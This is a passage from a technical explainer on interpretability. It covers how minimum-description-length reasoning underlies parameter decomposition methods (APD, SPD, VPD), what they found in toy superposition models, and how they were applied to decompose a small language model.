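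This estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate until the component is gone. Sharkey gave Filan an example where that is false. If an attention layer, the part of a language model that looks back at earlier words, already attends almost entirely to one word, small changes to its weights barely affect the output, but removing them could change it a lot. Sharkey isn't committed to using gradients, and the bit count doesn't depend on them, because it requires only a number for each component and a decision about which numbers are zero.

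Let α be the number of bits used for one attribution. A dense code sends the attributions of all C components, which takes Cα bits. A sparse code sends only the non-zero ones, each with the name of its component, which takes

Σ_c ‖A_c(x)‖₀ × (α + log₂ C)

bits, where ‖A_c(x)‖₀ is 1 if component c is active on the input and 0 if it isn't. This is the simple SAE formula with components in place of features.

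With C = 1,000 and α = 8, the dense code takes 8,000 bits. The sparse code takes 8 + 9.97, or about 18, bits per active component, so five active components take about 90 bits. The sparse code is shorter when at most 445 components are active.

Beating the dense code is a weak test of sparsity, though, because a network could pass it while using 95% of its components on every input. The figure of 445 comes from specifying the active components one at a time. A code that specifies the whole active set at once, like the one Ramírez and Sapiro used for image patches, takes about 7,890 bits with 950 of the 1,000 components active, compared with 8,000 for the dense code.

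### Components of any size

A rank-one matrix can't produce a quarter turn in two dimensions, because all its outputs lie along a single line. A quarter turn requires the sum of two rank-one matrices. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. If a component has parts in several layers, its total rank is the sum of the ranks of those parts.

Suppose two rank-one matrices are always needed on the same inputs. Listed as two components, they take two names and two attributions, or 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, which is about 36 in the example. Listed as one component, they take one name and two attributions, or log₂ C + 2α bits, which is about 26. Ten such matrices would take about 180 bits separately and 90 together. Allowing for components of any size gives the general formula:

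L(x) = Σ over active components of (α × total rank + log₂ C).

Collecting the terms splits it into two parts:

L(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components).

Braun and colleagues call these the minimality term and the simplicity term. For an input that needs three components with ranks 1, 1 and 4, the minimality term is 3 × 9.97 ≈ 30 bits and the simplicity term is 6 × 8 = 48 bits, where 6 is the sum of the ranks.

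The minimality and simplicity terms trade off against each other. If only minimality counted, the best decomposition would be a single component containing the whole network, which is always active and explains nothing. Simplicity alone would favour splitting everything into rank-one pieces, even when some of them only ever work together.

Rank is a stand-in for how much "computational machinery" a component uses, and Sharkey told Filan that his team isn't fully happy with it. One reason is that it treats layers as special. A mechanism spread over three layers, with one direction in each, adds 24 bits, while the same amount of work in one layer might add only 8. Researchers have no general reason to expect a mechanism to be more complicated because it is spread over several layers.

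Filan also asked why the method counts the components used on each input instead of the total number. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input uses three, but the network has six. Sharkey replied that they do want few components overall, but in the formula the total, C, affects the length only through log₂ C. With six rank-one components, describing three active ones takes 31.8 bits. If both inputs could use the same three, the length would be 28.8 bits, so sharing components shortens the description only slightly.

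### When two components count as one

Few pairs of components will always fire together, so the formula has to settle how much overlap is enough to merge them. Take two rank-one components that each fire on s inputs, and let q be the share of those firings that they have in common. Separately they take

2s(α + log₂ C)

bits over the dataset. The merged component fires whenever either of them would, which is on 2s − qs inputs, and each time it takes 2α + log₂ C bits. Merging therefore makes the description shorter when

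(2 − q)(2α + log₂ C) < 2(α + log₂ C).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2α < q(2α + log₂ C), or

q > 2α / (2α + log₂ C).

In the example, the threshold is 16 / 25.97, or 62%. If each component fires on 100 inputs and they share 70, the pair takes 3,593 bits separately and 3,376 merged. If they share only 50, the merged component takes 3,895 bits, so they stay separate. (Merging also reduces C by one, but with a thousand components that hardly matters.)

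| α (bits) | Overlap needed to merge, C = 1,000 | Overlap needed to merge, C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 9% |
| 8 | 62% | 45% |
| 32 | 87% | 76% |
| 128 | 96% | 93% |

At α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, so merging any two components that are ever active together shortens the description. Components that are never active together also merge, because having fewer components makes each name shorter. The process ends with one component, the original network, whose name takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

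As α grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%. Braun and colleagues write that every component then has rank one. This holds for pairs that sometimes activate separately, but two components that always activate together would still merge at every finite α, because merging them leaves one fewer component to name and adds no rank.

For the same network and data, a low α gives a few large components and a high α gives many small ones, so Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. α was introduced as the precision of a number in a message, but it also determines how many mechanisms the network appears to have.

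The rule changes when one component fires more often than the other. Suppose the rarer one fires only when the common one does, as "bird" does with "animal". If the two are separate, the rarer one adds α + log₂ C bits each time it fires. If they are merged, it adds α bits every time the common one fires, whether or not it is needed. Merging shortens the description only if the rarer component fires on more than α / (α + log₂ C) of the occasions when the common one does, or 44.5% in the example. A specialised mechanism that fires only alongside a general one can therefore remain a separate component if it is needed much less often.

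The formula merges parts that are active on every input, such as the steering wheel and the speedometer in Filan's car, because that saves about 10 bits per input. But the saving exists only because every component's name has the same length. An ideal code would use no bits to report that an always-active component is active, so the two parts would have the same description length whether merged or separate.

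### Why the components must add up to the network

So far, nothing ties the components to the network they are supposed to describe. Without some restriction, the shortest description could use a set of small, unrelated networks, one for each task, and name whichever one gives the right answer. Different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so matching the outputs isn't enough to show that the components describe this network. Braun and colleagues therefore require faithfulness, which means that the components must sum to the trained parameters θ*:

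θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Faithfulness isn't enough by itself, as Braun and colleagues show with a counterexample. Take the unrelated specialist networks as components 1 to C − 1, and define the last component as whatever is left over:

P_C = θ* − (P₁ + … + P_{C−1}).

The sum is now exactly right, and each input still needs only one specialist. The description is short and faithful, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

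The quarter turn from the earlier example shows how this cheat would work. An honest description uses one component, the rank-two matrix R, and takes 16 bits per input. The cheat instead uses five rank-one pieces, each of which turns one corner of the pentagon and ignores everything at right angles to it. The five pieces add up to 2.5R, so the leftover component is −1.5R. A French text now needs only the French piece, which takes 8 bits plus log₂ 6 bits to identify it among the six components, or 10.6 in all. If the features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the cheat gives the shorter description, even though the network contains no such pieces.

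Braun and colleagues rule this out with a stricter definition of "inactive". A component counts as inactive on an input only if the output stays about the same when it is removed, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other inactive components. In the example, four pieces and the leftover component seem inactive on the French text. Their effects on this input cancel, so the output stays correct if all five are removed or shrunk by the same fraction. But removing only the leftover component makes the output 2.5 times too large, and removing only the four pieces halves the output and reverses its direction. So the five don't count as inactive under this definition, and the description would have to name more of them.

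The definition specifies "any combination" because partial removal would not have exposed the cheat if every inactive component had shrunk at the same rate.

A genuine decomposition can pass the test even when its components interfere. The pentagon's readout matrix has rank two, but it is the exact sum of five rank-one pieces, one for each feature. On a French text, the piece for computer code adds 0.31 to the code output, and the constant of −0.31 brings this back to zero. Removing the piece entirely leaves −0.31, and removing part of it leaves a value between −0.31 and zero. ReLU turns all of these values into zero, so only the French piece is needed.

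On the French text that mentions a date, the network's output wrongly indicates computer code. The description covers what the network actually does, including its mistakes, so it must name the readout piece for code, which this output depends on.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turn the same condition into a definition of how important a component is. Each component gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Its weights are then multiplied by

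m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The output must stay about the same for every possible choice of the r values across all components at once. A component with g = 1 must stay at full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. If g = 0.3, the component can shrink to 30% but no further.

Nobody can check this condition directly, because with 1,000 components and five active, there are 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to keep or remove the other 995, even before counting partial removals. Researchers have to estimate whether it holds or test a sample of the combinations instead.

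The condition can also be too strict. In the constructions of *Circuits in Superposition*, inactive circuits still add a little noise to the output. Suppose each of the 995 inactive components shifts the output by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing a random selection typically shifts the output by at most about 0.03, but removing only the ones that push it down shifts it by about 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the decomposition would pass almost every random test and fail the worst case.

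Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, say they have no fully satisfying answer to this problem. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that someone studying or editing the network might make. They also concede that the idle circuits in such a case are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful. That seems right, but restricting the removals makes the number of active components depend on which removals people consider realistic, as well as on the tolerance.

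Together, the sum and the strict definition of "inactive" make up what Braun and colleagues call the assumption of parameter linearity. The method can find any distinct mechanisms in a network only if the network stores them as vectors that add up in this way, at least approximately. Suppose two jobs both need the same weight at its full value of 2. If the weight were split into 1 and 1, each job would need both halves, so both halves would be active on both jobs. The method would have to return a component shared by the two jobs instead of a mechanism for each.

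### What the receiver needs to know

Every description length assumes a receiver who uses the message for some purpose. With an SAE, the receiver needs the feature strengths because the decoder can't reconstruct the activation without them. It is much less clear why a receiver would need the attributions.

When Braun and colleagues announced their method online, a reader questioned the formula's simplicity term. The reader argued that a component's attribution is one number, whatever its rank, so an active component should take log₂ C + α bits, with α counted once instead of once for each rank. An author replied that the idea was to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying. Bob, who computes the attributions, could add them up for each component before sending them to Alice, because she doesn't need the separate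 numbers to know which components to switch on. The author suggested that Alice might be studying how the network reached its output, with Bob doing the heavy calculations for her, but didn't claim to have settled the question. The reader proposed keeping the rank penalty as a reasonable extra requirement, though this would make the method less conceptually unified.

The objection matters more than that suggests, because the rank term keeps the network divided into components. Without it, a merged component would take no more bits than either of its parts, so merging would always shorten the description. The shortest description would be the whole network as one component, with a single 8-bit attribution.

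The objection can be taken further. If Alice only wants to run the network with the inactive components removed, she can add up the active ones at full strength, so she needs their names but not their attributions, which is the case α = 0. Since she already has all the components, she could also add them all up and run the whole network on the input without receiving any names. A receiver who wants only the output therefore doesn't need a decomposition, just as a receiver who has been sent GPT-2 once needs only the text after that.

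In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the same formula but changed what α stands for and replaced Alice with two kinds of receiver. The first reads descriptions for a whole dataset. It gets all the components once and then needs only the names of the active ones for each input, at log₂ C bits each. The second reads the description of a single input in isolation. It doesn't have the components, so the message must include the numbers in the matrices, and the message's length is proportional to the total rank.

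This gives the rank term a purpose that doesn't involve attributions, but α is no longer a literal number of bits. In a layer that maps 768 dimensions to 768, a rank-one matrix has 1,536 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 8 bits each. If α were 12,288, two components would have to share more than 99.9% of their firings before merging. A value of 8 amounts to sending one description in every 1,536 to someone who doesn't have the components. (The proportionality to rank is also rough, since a rank-one matrix in a larger layer has more numbers in it.)

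Bushnaq and colleagues say that α measures how much they care about the length of each separate description. They assume that longer descriptions are harder to understand, and that people can combine explanations more easily when the same components recur across inputs. Both assumptions are plausible, but they concern human readers, and coding theory can't determine how to weigh one against the other.

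To help choose α, they solve the merging rule for it:

α < q / (1 − q) × (log₂ C) / 2.

With 1,000 components, a researcher who wants two components to merge once they share 90% of their firings should set α to about 45. The researcher therefore decides first how much overlap makes two components one mechanism, and the bit count follows from that decision.

Filan had expected MDL to make this kind of choice, as it does when it selects the degree of a polynomial. He suggested that errors could be converted into bits, and that parameter precision could be set by rounding the parameters and seeing how much damage this does. Sharkey thought the current method could be improved, but he expected a set of best trade-offs rather than a single best decomposition. Researchers still have to choose the allowed error and the level of simplicity before asking how few components can be active.

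### What the formula leaves out

Like the SAE count, the formula omits the bits that describe the parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as needed only once. Describing 10,000 rank-one components of a 768 by 768 matrix takes about 123 million bits, or 0.12 bits per token over a billion tokens.

Leaving it out does less harm here than it did for SAEs, because the rules on summing and removal already make a lookup table very hard to build. The omission doesn't affect the merging rule either, because two rank-one matrices contain the same numbers whether they have one name or two. The names are also short. A name in GPT-2 small would take at most 27 bits if a network can't have more components than parameters.

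The formula also omits the nonlinear steps between the components. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the whole calculation, including these steps, and call the length of the parameters used "merely a proxy" for it. A rank-one matrix that feeds a thousand neurons adds the same α bits to the simplicity term as one that feeds a single neuron, although a full description would have to explain a thousand ReLU operations instead of one.

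## How are mechanisms found by minimising this length, and do toy models confirm it?

Researchers find a network's components by gradient descent, the same method that trained the network, starting from random components and repeatedly adjusting their numbers to lower a loss. The bit count can't be that loss, because it counts active components and adds up their ranks, and these counts don't respond to small changes. If a component's attribution falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the component is still active, so the bit count stays the same and gradient descent can't tell that the change was an improvement. Rank has the same problem. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to each other. The sizes of those pieces are its singular values, and its rank is the number that aren't zero. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 therefore has rank two, just like one with singular values 1 and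 1.

Two methods replace the counts with quantities that change smoothly. Both were first tried on small networks whose mechanisms their designers thought they knew.

### Fixing the number of active components

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the trained weights and the sum of the components. It penalises a mismatch but does not force it to zero, so the components add up to the trained weights only approximately.

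The minimality loss is a proxy for the number of active components. APD runs the original network on a batch of inputs and estimates each component's attribution from gradients. It sums the k components with the largest attributions, runs the inputs again using only the summed weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. This trains the selected components to reproduce the network's output on those inputs without the others.

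MDL usually means fixing the error and then minimising the number of bits. In APD, the researcher instead fixes k, and training minimises the error. With 130 components and k = 1.28, naming the active components takes 1.28 × 7.0 = 9.0 bits per input throughout training. If k is wrong, minimising the loss will not correct it.

(k can be a fraction because APD applies it to whole batches. For 2,048 inputs and k = 1.28, it keeps the 2,621 largest attributions in the batch, so one input may use four components and another none.)

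The gradient estimate needs one backward pass for each network output. That is 100 passes for the largest toy model here, but it would be 50,257 for GPT-2's prediction of a single token, unless an approximation that uses less compute works.

The simplicity loss stands in for rank. For each active component, APD adds up its singular values λ raised to a power p, usually 0.9:

Σ |λ|^p.

This penalty is a power of the Schatten norm. At p = 0.9, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while one with singular values 1 and 0.01 has a penalty of 1.016, so the second scores as nearly rank one. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so APD represents each component as a sum of products UVᵀ and uses the length of U times the length of V in their place.

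The replacement still favours components with few directions but, unlike rank, it also depends on their size. Halving a component leaves its rank unchanged but cuts this penalty by 46%. The weights α and β also no longer have a meaning in bits. In the toy experiments they were set by tuning, with β ranging from 1 to 10 and α from 0.7 to 20. Braun and colleagues also tried a version without k, which penalised the attributions themselves and so let the number of active components vary. This version is closer to the bit count, but it worked less well in early trials, for reasons they didn't find.

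### Recovering features from superposition

The first test was the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix W has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present. The expected mechanisms are therefore five rank-one matrices, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisations can't find them, because W has rank two and they return at most as many pieces as the rank.

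APD found all five. Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the matching column of the component that fits it best. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, which corresponds to an angle of under four degrees. In a larger model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average was 0.996.

The lengths matched less well, with the components' columns only 0.893 times as long as the originals in the small model and 0.935 times in the larger one. SAEs have a similar defect, called shrinkage, which a penalty on size can cause. Suppose a strength s ought to be 1, and the loss is (1 − s)² + 0.2s. The minimum is at s = 0.9, because reducing s slightly below 1 adds almost no error but lowers the penalty. In APD the components must still sum to W, so the missing length ends up in components that belong to other features. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference makes this worse, because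 the small model's outputs are noisy and the chosen components may learn small amounts of other mechanisms to reproduce the noise.

The cosine and length scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each is computed on one column at a time and leaves out the rest of the component. Even a single component equal to W would score a perfect 1 on both. The evidence that APD separated the features comes from plots of the individual components, which in the small model show one main column each.

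The result on the small model was also brittle. It required taking attributions from the components being trained instead of from the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. The values of k are also odd. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, so the larger model has two features active on average, yet the run used k = 1. Some weak features may need no component, since the ReLU removes weak signals, but nobody could have determined the right k from the network beforehand.

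### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

The second test concerns computation. The network takes 100 inputs, each zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input x, it has to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to a 1,000-dimensional vector, giving each input its own direction. This vector goes straight to the output, supplying the x term, and also passes through a layer of 50 neurons, which has to supply the ReLU(x) term. Braun and colleagues call the task compressed computation because there are twice as many functions as neurons.

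The trained network got a lower error than it would have by giving 50 functions one neuron each and ignoring the other 50 functions. It spread every function over several neurons and used every neuron for several functions.

APD started with 130 components because some always die during training. It found components that each computed one of the 100 functions. For most inputs, the corresponding component used the same neurons as the original network, again with some shrinkage.

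To test whether the components were separate, the experimenters removed a random half of them, thousands of times. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error was large when the removed half included those components. The test only samples the combinations covered by the strict definition of "inactive", so it can't rule out a rare combination that does more damage.

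The errors in this test fell into two clusters instead of one because some components partly computed a second function. Choosing k involves a trade-off. At k = 1.28, a batch of 2,048 inputs has about 2,048 active functions but 2,621 places to fill, and APD fills the spare places by spreading some functions over several components. The error was therefore large for a noticeable minority of functions when only one component was allowed per input. At k = 1, fewer functions were spread out, but about half of all batches had more active functions than places, and more components computed two functions in full.

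Minimising the ideal bit count would not have merged those pairs. Two functions that are each active on 1% of inputs, independently, share 1% of their firings. By the merging rule, with 100 components, merging them shortens the description only if α is below about 0.03 bits. So the mixed components result from the substitute for the bit count and from the training, not from the goal of a short description.

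A third network had the same task, with its 50 neurons split between two layers. APD found components that ran across both layers, an advantage over SAEs trained on one layer, but more of them computed two functions. Forcing every component to have rank one in each layer almost removed both faults, since a rank-one matrix can't compute two functions that use different neurons.

Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand that computes four wave-like functions, each turned on by its own input switch. APD approximately recovered the weights for each function, but the paper calls that run cherry-picked, and small changes to the settings made the results diverge widely.

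In general, the outcome depended heavily on the loss weights and, to a lesser extent, on k, and the experimenters often needed extensive tuning to reach the known answer. This tuning isn't possible with a language model, because the correct answer isn't known.

Memory is the other obstacle, because each component can be as large as the whole network. In the 100-function model, 130 components of 100,000 weights each have 13 million weights in total. For GPT-2 small, 10,000 components would have more than a trillion.

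### Random removals and learned importances

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), posted in June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues kept APD's faithfulness loss but changed all the other parts that caused this trouble.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces UVᵀ, called subcomponents, and the number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a subcomponent has 1,536 numbers, while an APD component could have 589,824.

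SPD uses causal importance, g, in place of k and gradient attributions. For each subcomponent, g is the fraction that must be kept on a given input. A tiny network attached to the subcomponent predicts g from one number, the dot product of V with the incoming activation. To test the prediction, training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, runs the network with these altered weights, and penalises any change in the output. A second version of the test alters one layer at a time, which makes the signal less noisy. If the predicted g is too low, some of the random reductions will change the output, and the loss will push g up.

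Predicting g = 1 everywhere would always pass this test, so a further loss pushes the importances down:

Σ |g|^p.

When every g is either 0 or 1, this sum equals the number of active subcomponents. It is therefore closer to the ideal count than anything in APD, and the number of active subcomponents is learned in training rather than set in advance.

In SPD, the power p can even be 2. This would be a poor choice in an SAE, because replacing a feature of strength 1 with two copies of strength ½ would cut the penalty from 1 to 2 × ¼ = ½. But splitting an SPD subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because both halves are still needed and each keeps an importance near 1.

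The simplicity loss is no longer needed because every subcomponent has rank one, so the number of active subcomponents already equals their total rank. Shrinkage should also disappear, because the penalty now applies to marking a subcomponent as needed rather than to its size.

Unlike the ideal formula, SPD does not group pieces into larger mechanisms. In the formula, pieces that are always active together share one name, which saves bits. SPD names each piece separately, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave the grouping to a later clustering step. For the toy models, they grouped the pieces by eye, since they knew what to expect.

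| Part of the ideal criterion | Stand-in in APD | Stand-in in SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Components sum to the network | Squared difference from the weights | Squared difference from the weights |
| Few active components | k, set beforehand | Sum of predicted importances |
| Low total rank | Sum of singular values to the power p | None, as every piece has rank one |
| Inactive parts removable in any combination | Gradient estimate | Random partial removals |
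| One name for parts that work together | Components of any rank | Left to later clustering |

### The same networks again

On the superposition models, SPD matched the directions to three decimal places and nearly eliminated the shrinkage.

| Model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
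| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A perfect cosine is also stronger evidence here than it was for APD. All the columns of a rank-one matrix point along the same line, so one subcomponent can't match two corners of a pentagon, and matching all five columns takes five different subcomponents. The result held across random seeds and took less tuning than APD.

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested a version of the model with an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the compression and the readout, much like the rotation in Sharkey's example. Of the 20 subcomponents available for this matrix, SPD used two, the fewest that can add up to a rank-two matrix, and both were active on almost every input. It used five for the compression, one per feature. This directly supports, though only in a very small network, the claim that a description of the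 parameters doesn't split a simple step just because the data are varied. APD failed on the same model.

For the 100 functions, SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, though it had only 100 available in that run. In the two-layer and three-layer versions it had 400 and 500 available and used 100 and 102, one for each function. APD couldn't handle three layers reliably. SPD's results on the deeper models varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer model the subcomponents were slightly too strong, which the paper doesn't explain.

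APD and SPD decompose the matrix that leads out of the neurons differently. APD divided it into about 100 pieces, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces, many of which were active together even when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 pieces as a single component of rank 50, and think APD's result was an error caused by a badly chosen k.

Judged by bit count alone, APD's decomposition is better. With α = 8 and one active input, APD's description needs one name out of 100 and a total rank of two, or about 23 bits, if its components have rank one in each matrix. SPD's description needs a rank-one component and the rank-50 component on every input, or about 421 bits. SPD's answer can be right only because the shorter description fails the removal test. When the experimenters raised the weight on the importance loss, SPD also divided the matrix into roughly one piece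 per function, and its reconstruction error went up. So whether this matrix has one mechanism or a hundred depends on how much reconstruction error is allowed.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a further doubt about whether SPD reaches the shortest description. SPD calculates each subcomponent's importance only from the input that subcomponent receives, but whether a later layer uses the result may depend on information the subcomponent never receives. SPD would then have to mark the subcomponent as active whenever its result might be used. They suggest importance functions that take information from the whole network.

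### Does the network compute 100 functions at all?

Braun and colleagues avoided the term "computation in superposition" for their 100-function network because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than such computation should. Their experiments on the question were inconclusive.

The first reanalysis, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), appeared on LessWrong in the same month as SPD, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) later published a paper under the same title. They traced the network's advantage to the random directions that carry the inputs. A thousand dimensions have room for 100 directions at right angles, but random ones overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. An input of 1 therefore also shows up as roughly ±0.03 at each of the other 99 outputs. If M is the matrix of these unwanted overlaps,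 with the sign reversed, the direct path delivers x − Mx instead of x, and the neurons have to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx

to make the total come out right. The network was being trained on two jobs, and only one of them was the intended one.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the random directions and trained 50 neurons on this sum directly, so that they could set M themselves. The baseline is a network that computes 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Its mean squared error is 1/6 on each ignored function, which averages to 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100. With sparse inputs and M set to zero, the trained network did no better than 0.083. With random overlaps it did better, and its advantage was largest when the overlaps were about 0.03, roughly their size in the original network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also highlights this peak.

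A network that had learned its low-error solution with the overlaps present lost it as soon as training continued on clean targets, and its error went back to 0.083.

The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M amplifies most, probably because half of a ReLU is linear: ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. Without M, the linear half weights all 100 inputs equally, so 50 neurons can capture only half of it. With M, overlaps make some directions count for more than others, so 50 well-chosen directions capture more than half. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone also achieved an error below 0.083, but they didn't match the trained network's error. Part of the network's solution therefore remains unexplained, which seems to justify the "probably" in the paper's title.

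This weakens the decompositions as confirmation but doesn't make them wrong, since APD and SPD are supposed to describe whatever a network does. The original argument was that each function had its own mechanism because the network computed each function, and it is now doubtful that the network does. SPD's 100 subcomponents in the first matrix are still plausible. But a matrix that maps 100 rarely active directions into 50 neurons divides into one piece per direction for the same reason as in the superposition models, whatever the neurons do next, so this result nearly repeats the first test.

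### A network that seems to do it

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 100 functions and 50 neurons but removed the direct path, so M was zero. Training with the usual squared error again produced a network that computed half the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained on the fourth power of the error.

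The fourth power penalises a few large errors more than many moderate ones. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half the functions and none on the others, and another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first network has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth-power error (0.41 against 0.5).

The network trained this way computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the best baseline that ignored half of them had a loss about 26 times higher. Every tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

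Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained how the network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The sets overlap little, so the output matrix can recover which input was present from the pattern of active neurons. When the researchers moved one input's neuron activity onto another input's set, the output corresponded to the second input every time.

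Given the sets, three numbers describe nearly everything else about the network: the weight from an input to its own neurons, the weight to all the others, and the scale of the output matrix, which is close to an inverse of the input matrix. A network built from the sets and these three numbers had a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained one. The two matrices contain 10,000 weights, which take 80,000 bits at 8 bits each, while listing the sets takes about 2,400 bits. Artificial sets designed to overlap little worked just as well, so a rule for generating them would be shorter still. The formula for active components doesn't count any of this saving, because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the parts.

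The two authors plan to test APD and SPD on the network. This would be a harder test than the 100-function model, because the network's designers worked out its mechanism without using either method.

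## What did the decomposition of a whole language model show?

The correct decomposition is known for the toy models but not for a language model, so researchers have to judge a language model's decomposition by what happens when they remove or edit its parts. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, a group centred on the interpretability company Goodfire, published such a test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

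The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then decomposed it. They left out the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and back, which holds more than half of the parameters. The other 28 million weights form 24 matrices, six per layer. In each layer, four belong to attention and two to the MLP, the block of neurons that processes each token separately.

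Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) keeps the rank-one subcomponents and predicted causal importances of SPD, but it changes how training tests the importances and adds a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often.

### Removals chosen to do damage

SPD tests its importances with random removals, which rarely include the most harmful combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model this way, an optimiser could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

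VPD therefore trains the decomposition to withstand such an optimiser, which adjusts the r values in the mask m = g + (1 − g)r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. Random removals stay in the loss so that training doesn't neglect the average case.

An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict, because it could exploit the slight noise from idle parts. For evaluation, the adversary must apply the same r values to a whole batch of texts, which makes it hard to exploit noise specific to one text.

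VPD also replaces SPD's tiny importance predictors, which each took a single number as input, with one network that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices at every token in the sequence, including later ones. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Like an SAE's encoder, it does not count toward the description length, but it increases the computation needed to find the description.

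### The frequency-minimality loss

A rank-one subcomponent can still perform two unrelated functions. If two unrelated circuits read different directions but write to the same neurons, their sum is also a rank-one matrix, and it is active whenever either circuit is. The penalty on importances does not favor separating them, because one subcomponent active on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the penalty as two active on 500 each. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that performed one function when their input reading was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.

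Their remedy is the frequency-minimality loss:

L = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_t |g_c(t)|^p × log₂(1 + Σ_t′ |g_c(t′)|^p),

where c runs over the subcomponents, and t and t′ over the N tokens in a batch. If importances are all 0 or 1, a subcomponent active on s tokens contributes s × log₂(1 + s), divided by N. The merged part in the example contributes about 9,970 before that division, and the two separate parts contribute about 8,970 together, so splitting now lowers the loss.

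Is this a description length? Only loosely. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the form was "largely motivated by empirical iteration", and they offer an argument from coding as a further motivation. It goes like this. Storing a subcomponent's numbers with b bits each leaves a rounding error of roughly 2^(−b). The error disturbs the output on each of the s tokens that use the subcomponent. If the disturbance grows with the square of the error, keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

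b ≥ ½ log₂ s + a constant.

Parts used often therefore need more precise numbers. Ramírez and Sapiro used the same half-logarithm for their dictionary of image patches.

The next step, multiplying those bits by the number of uses to get s log₂ s, is hard to justify. A receiver who keeps the dictionary needs each part only once. If the receiver gets a description of just one input, each part needs only enough precision for that input, however common the part is elsewhere. The product matches a code in which the sender fixes one precision per part and copies the whole part into every message that uses it, which is wasteful.

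The loss also penalizes each activation more for frequently active parts, whereas an efficient naming code would use fewer bits for them. Such a code uses −log₂ f bits to name a part active on a fraction f of tokens. The comparison below is for a training batch of 32,768 tokens.

| Share of tokens that use the part | Ideal name, bits per use | Frequency loss per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 5.1 |
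| 10% | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 15.0 |

The two columns add up to about 15 in every row, so the frequency loss is roughly a constant minus the length of the ideal name. During training, it has half the weight of the importance penalty, so each use of an always-active part is penalized about 2.4 times as much as each use of a part active on 0.1% of tokens. An ideal naming code would save about 1,000 bits per batch by merging the two unrelated circuits, which the frequency loss is meant to keep separate.

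The loss is still useful because it discourages parts that perform several functions, a fault that measuring rank would not reveal. But its success or failure is only weak evidence about the MDL principle. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as one possible proxy for simplicity, with no reason to think it is the best one.

### Ten thousand parts, two hundred at a time

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and ended with 9,972 whose average importance was more than negligible. On an average token, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero.

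| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so the subcomponents in use can't add up to the full weights. The remainder is in subcomponents that almost never matter and in a small leftover matrix for each of the 24. Training treats these leftover matrices as removable on every input.

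How well the model predicts text depends on what happens to the parts marked as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues report the prediction loss and the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

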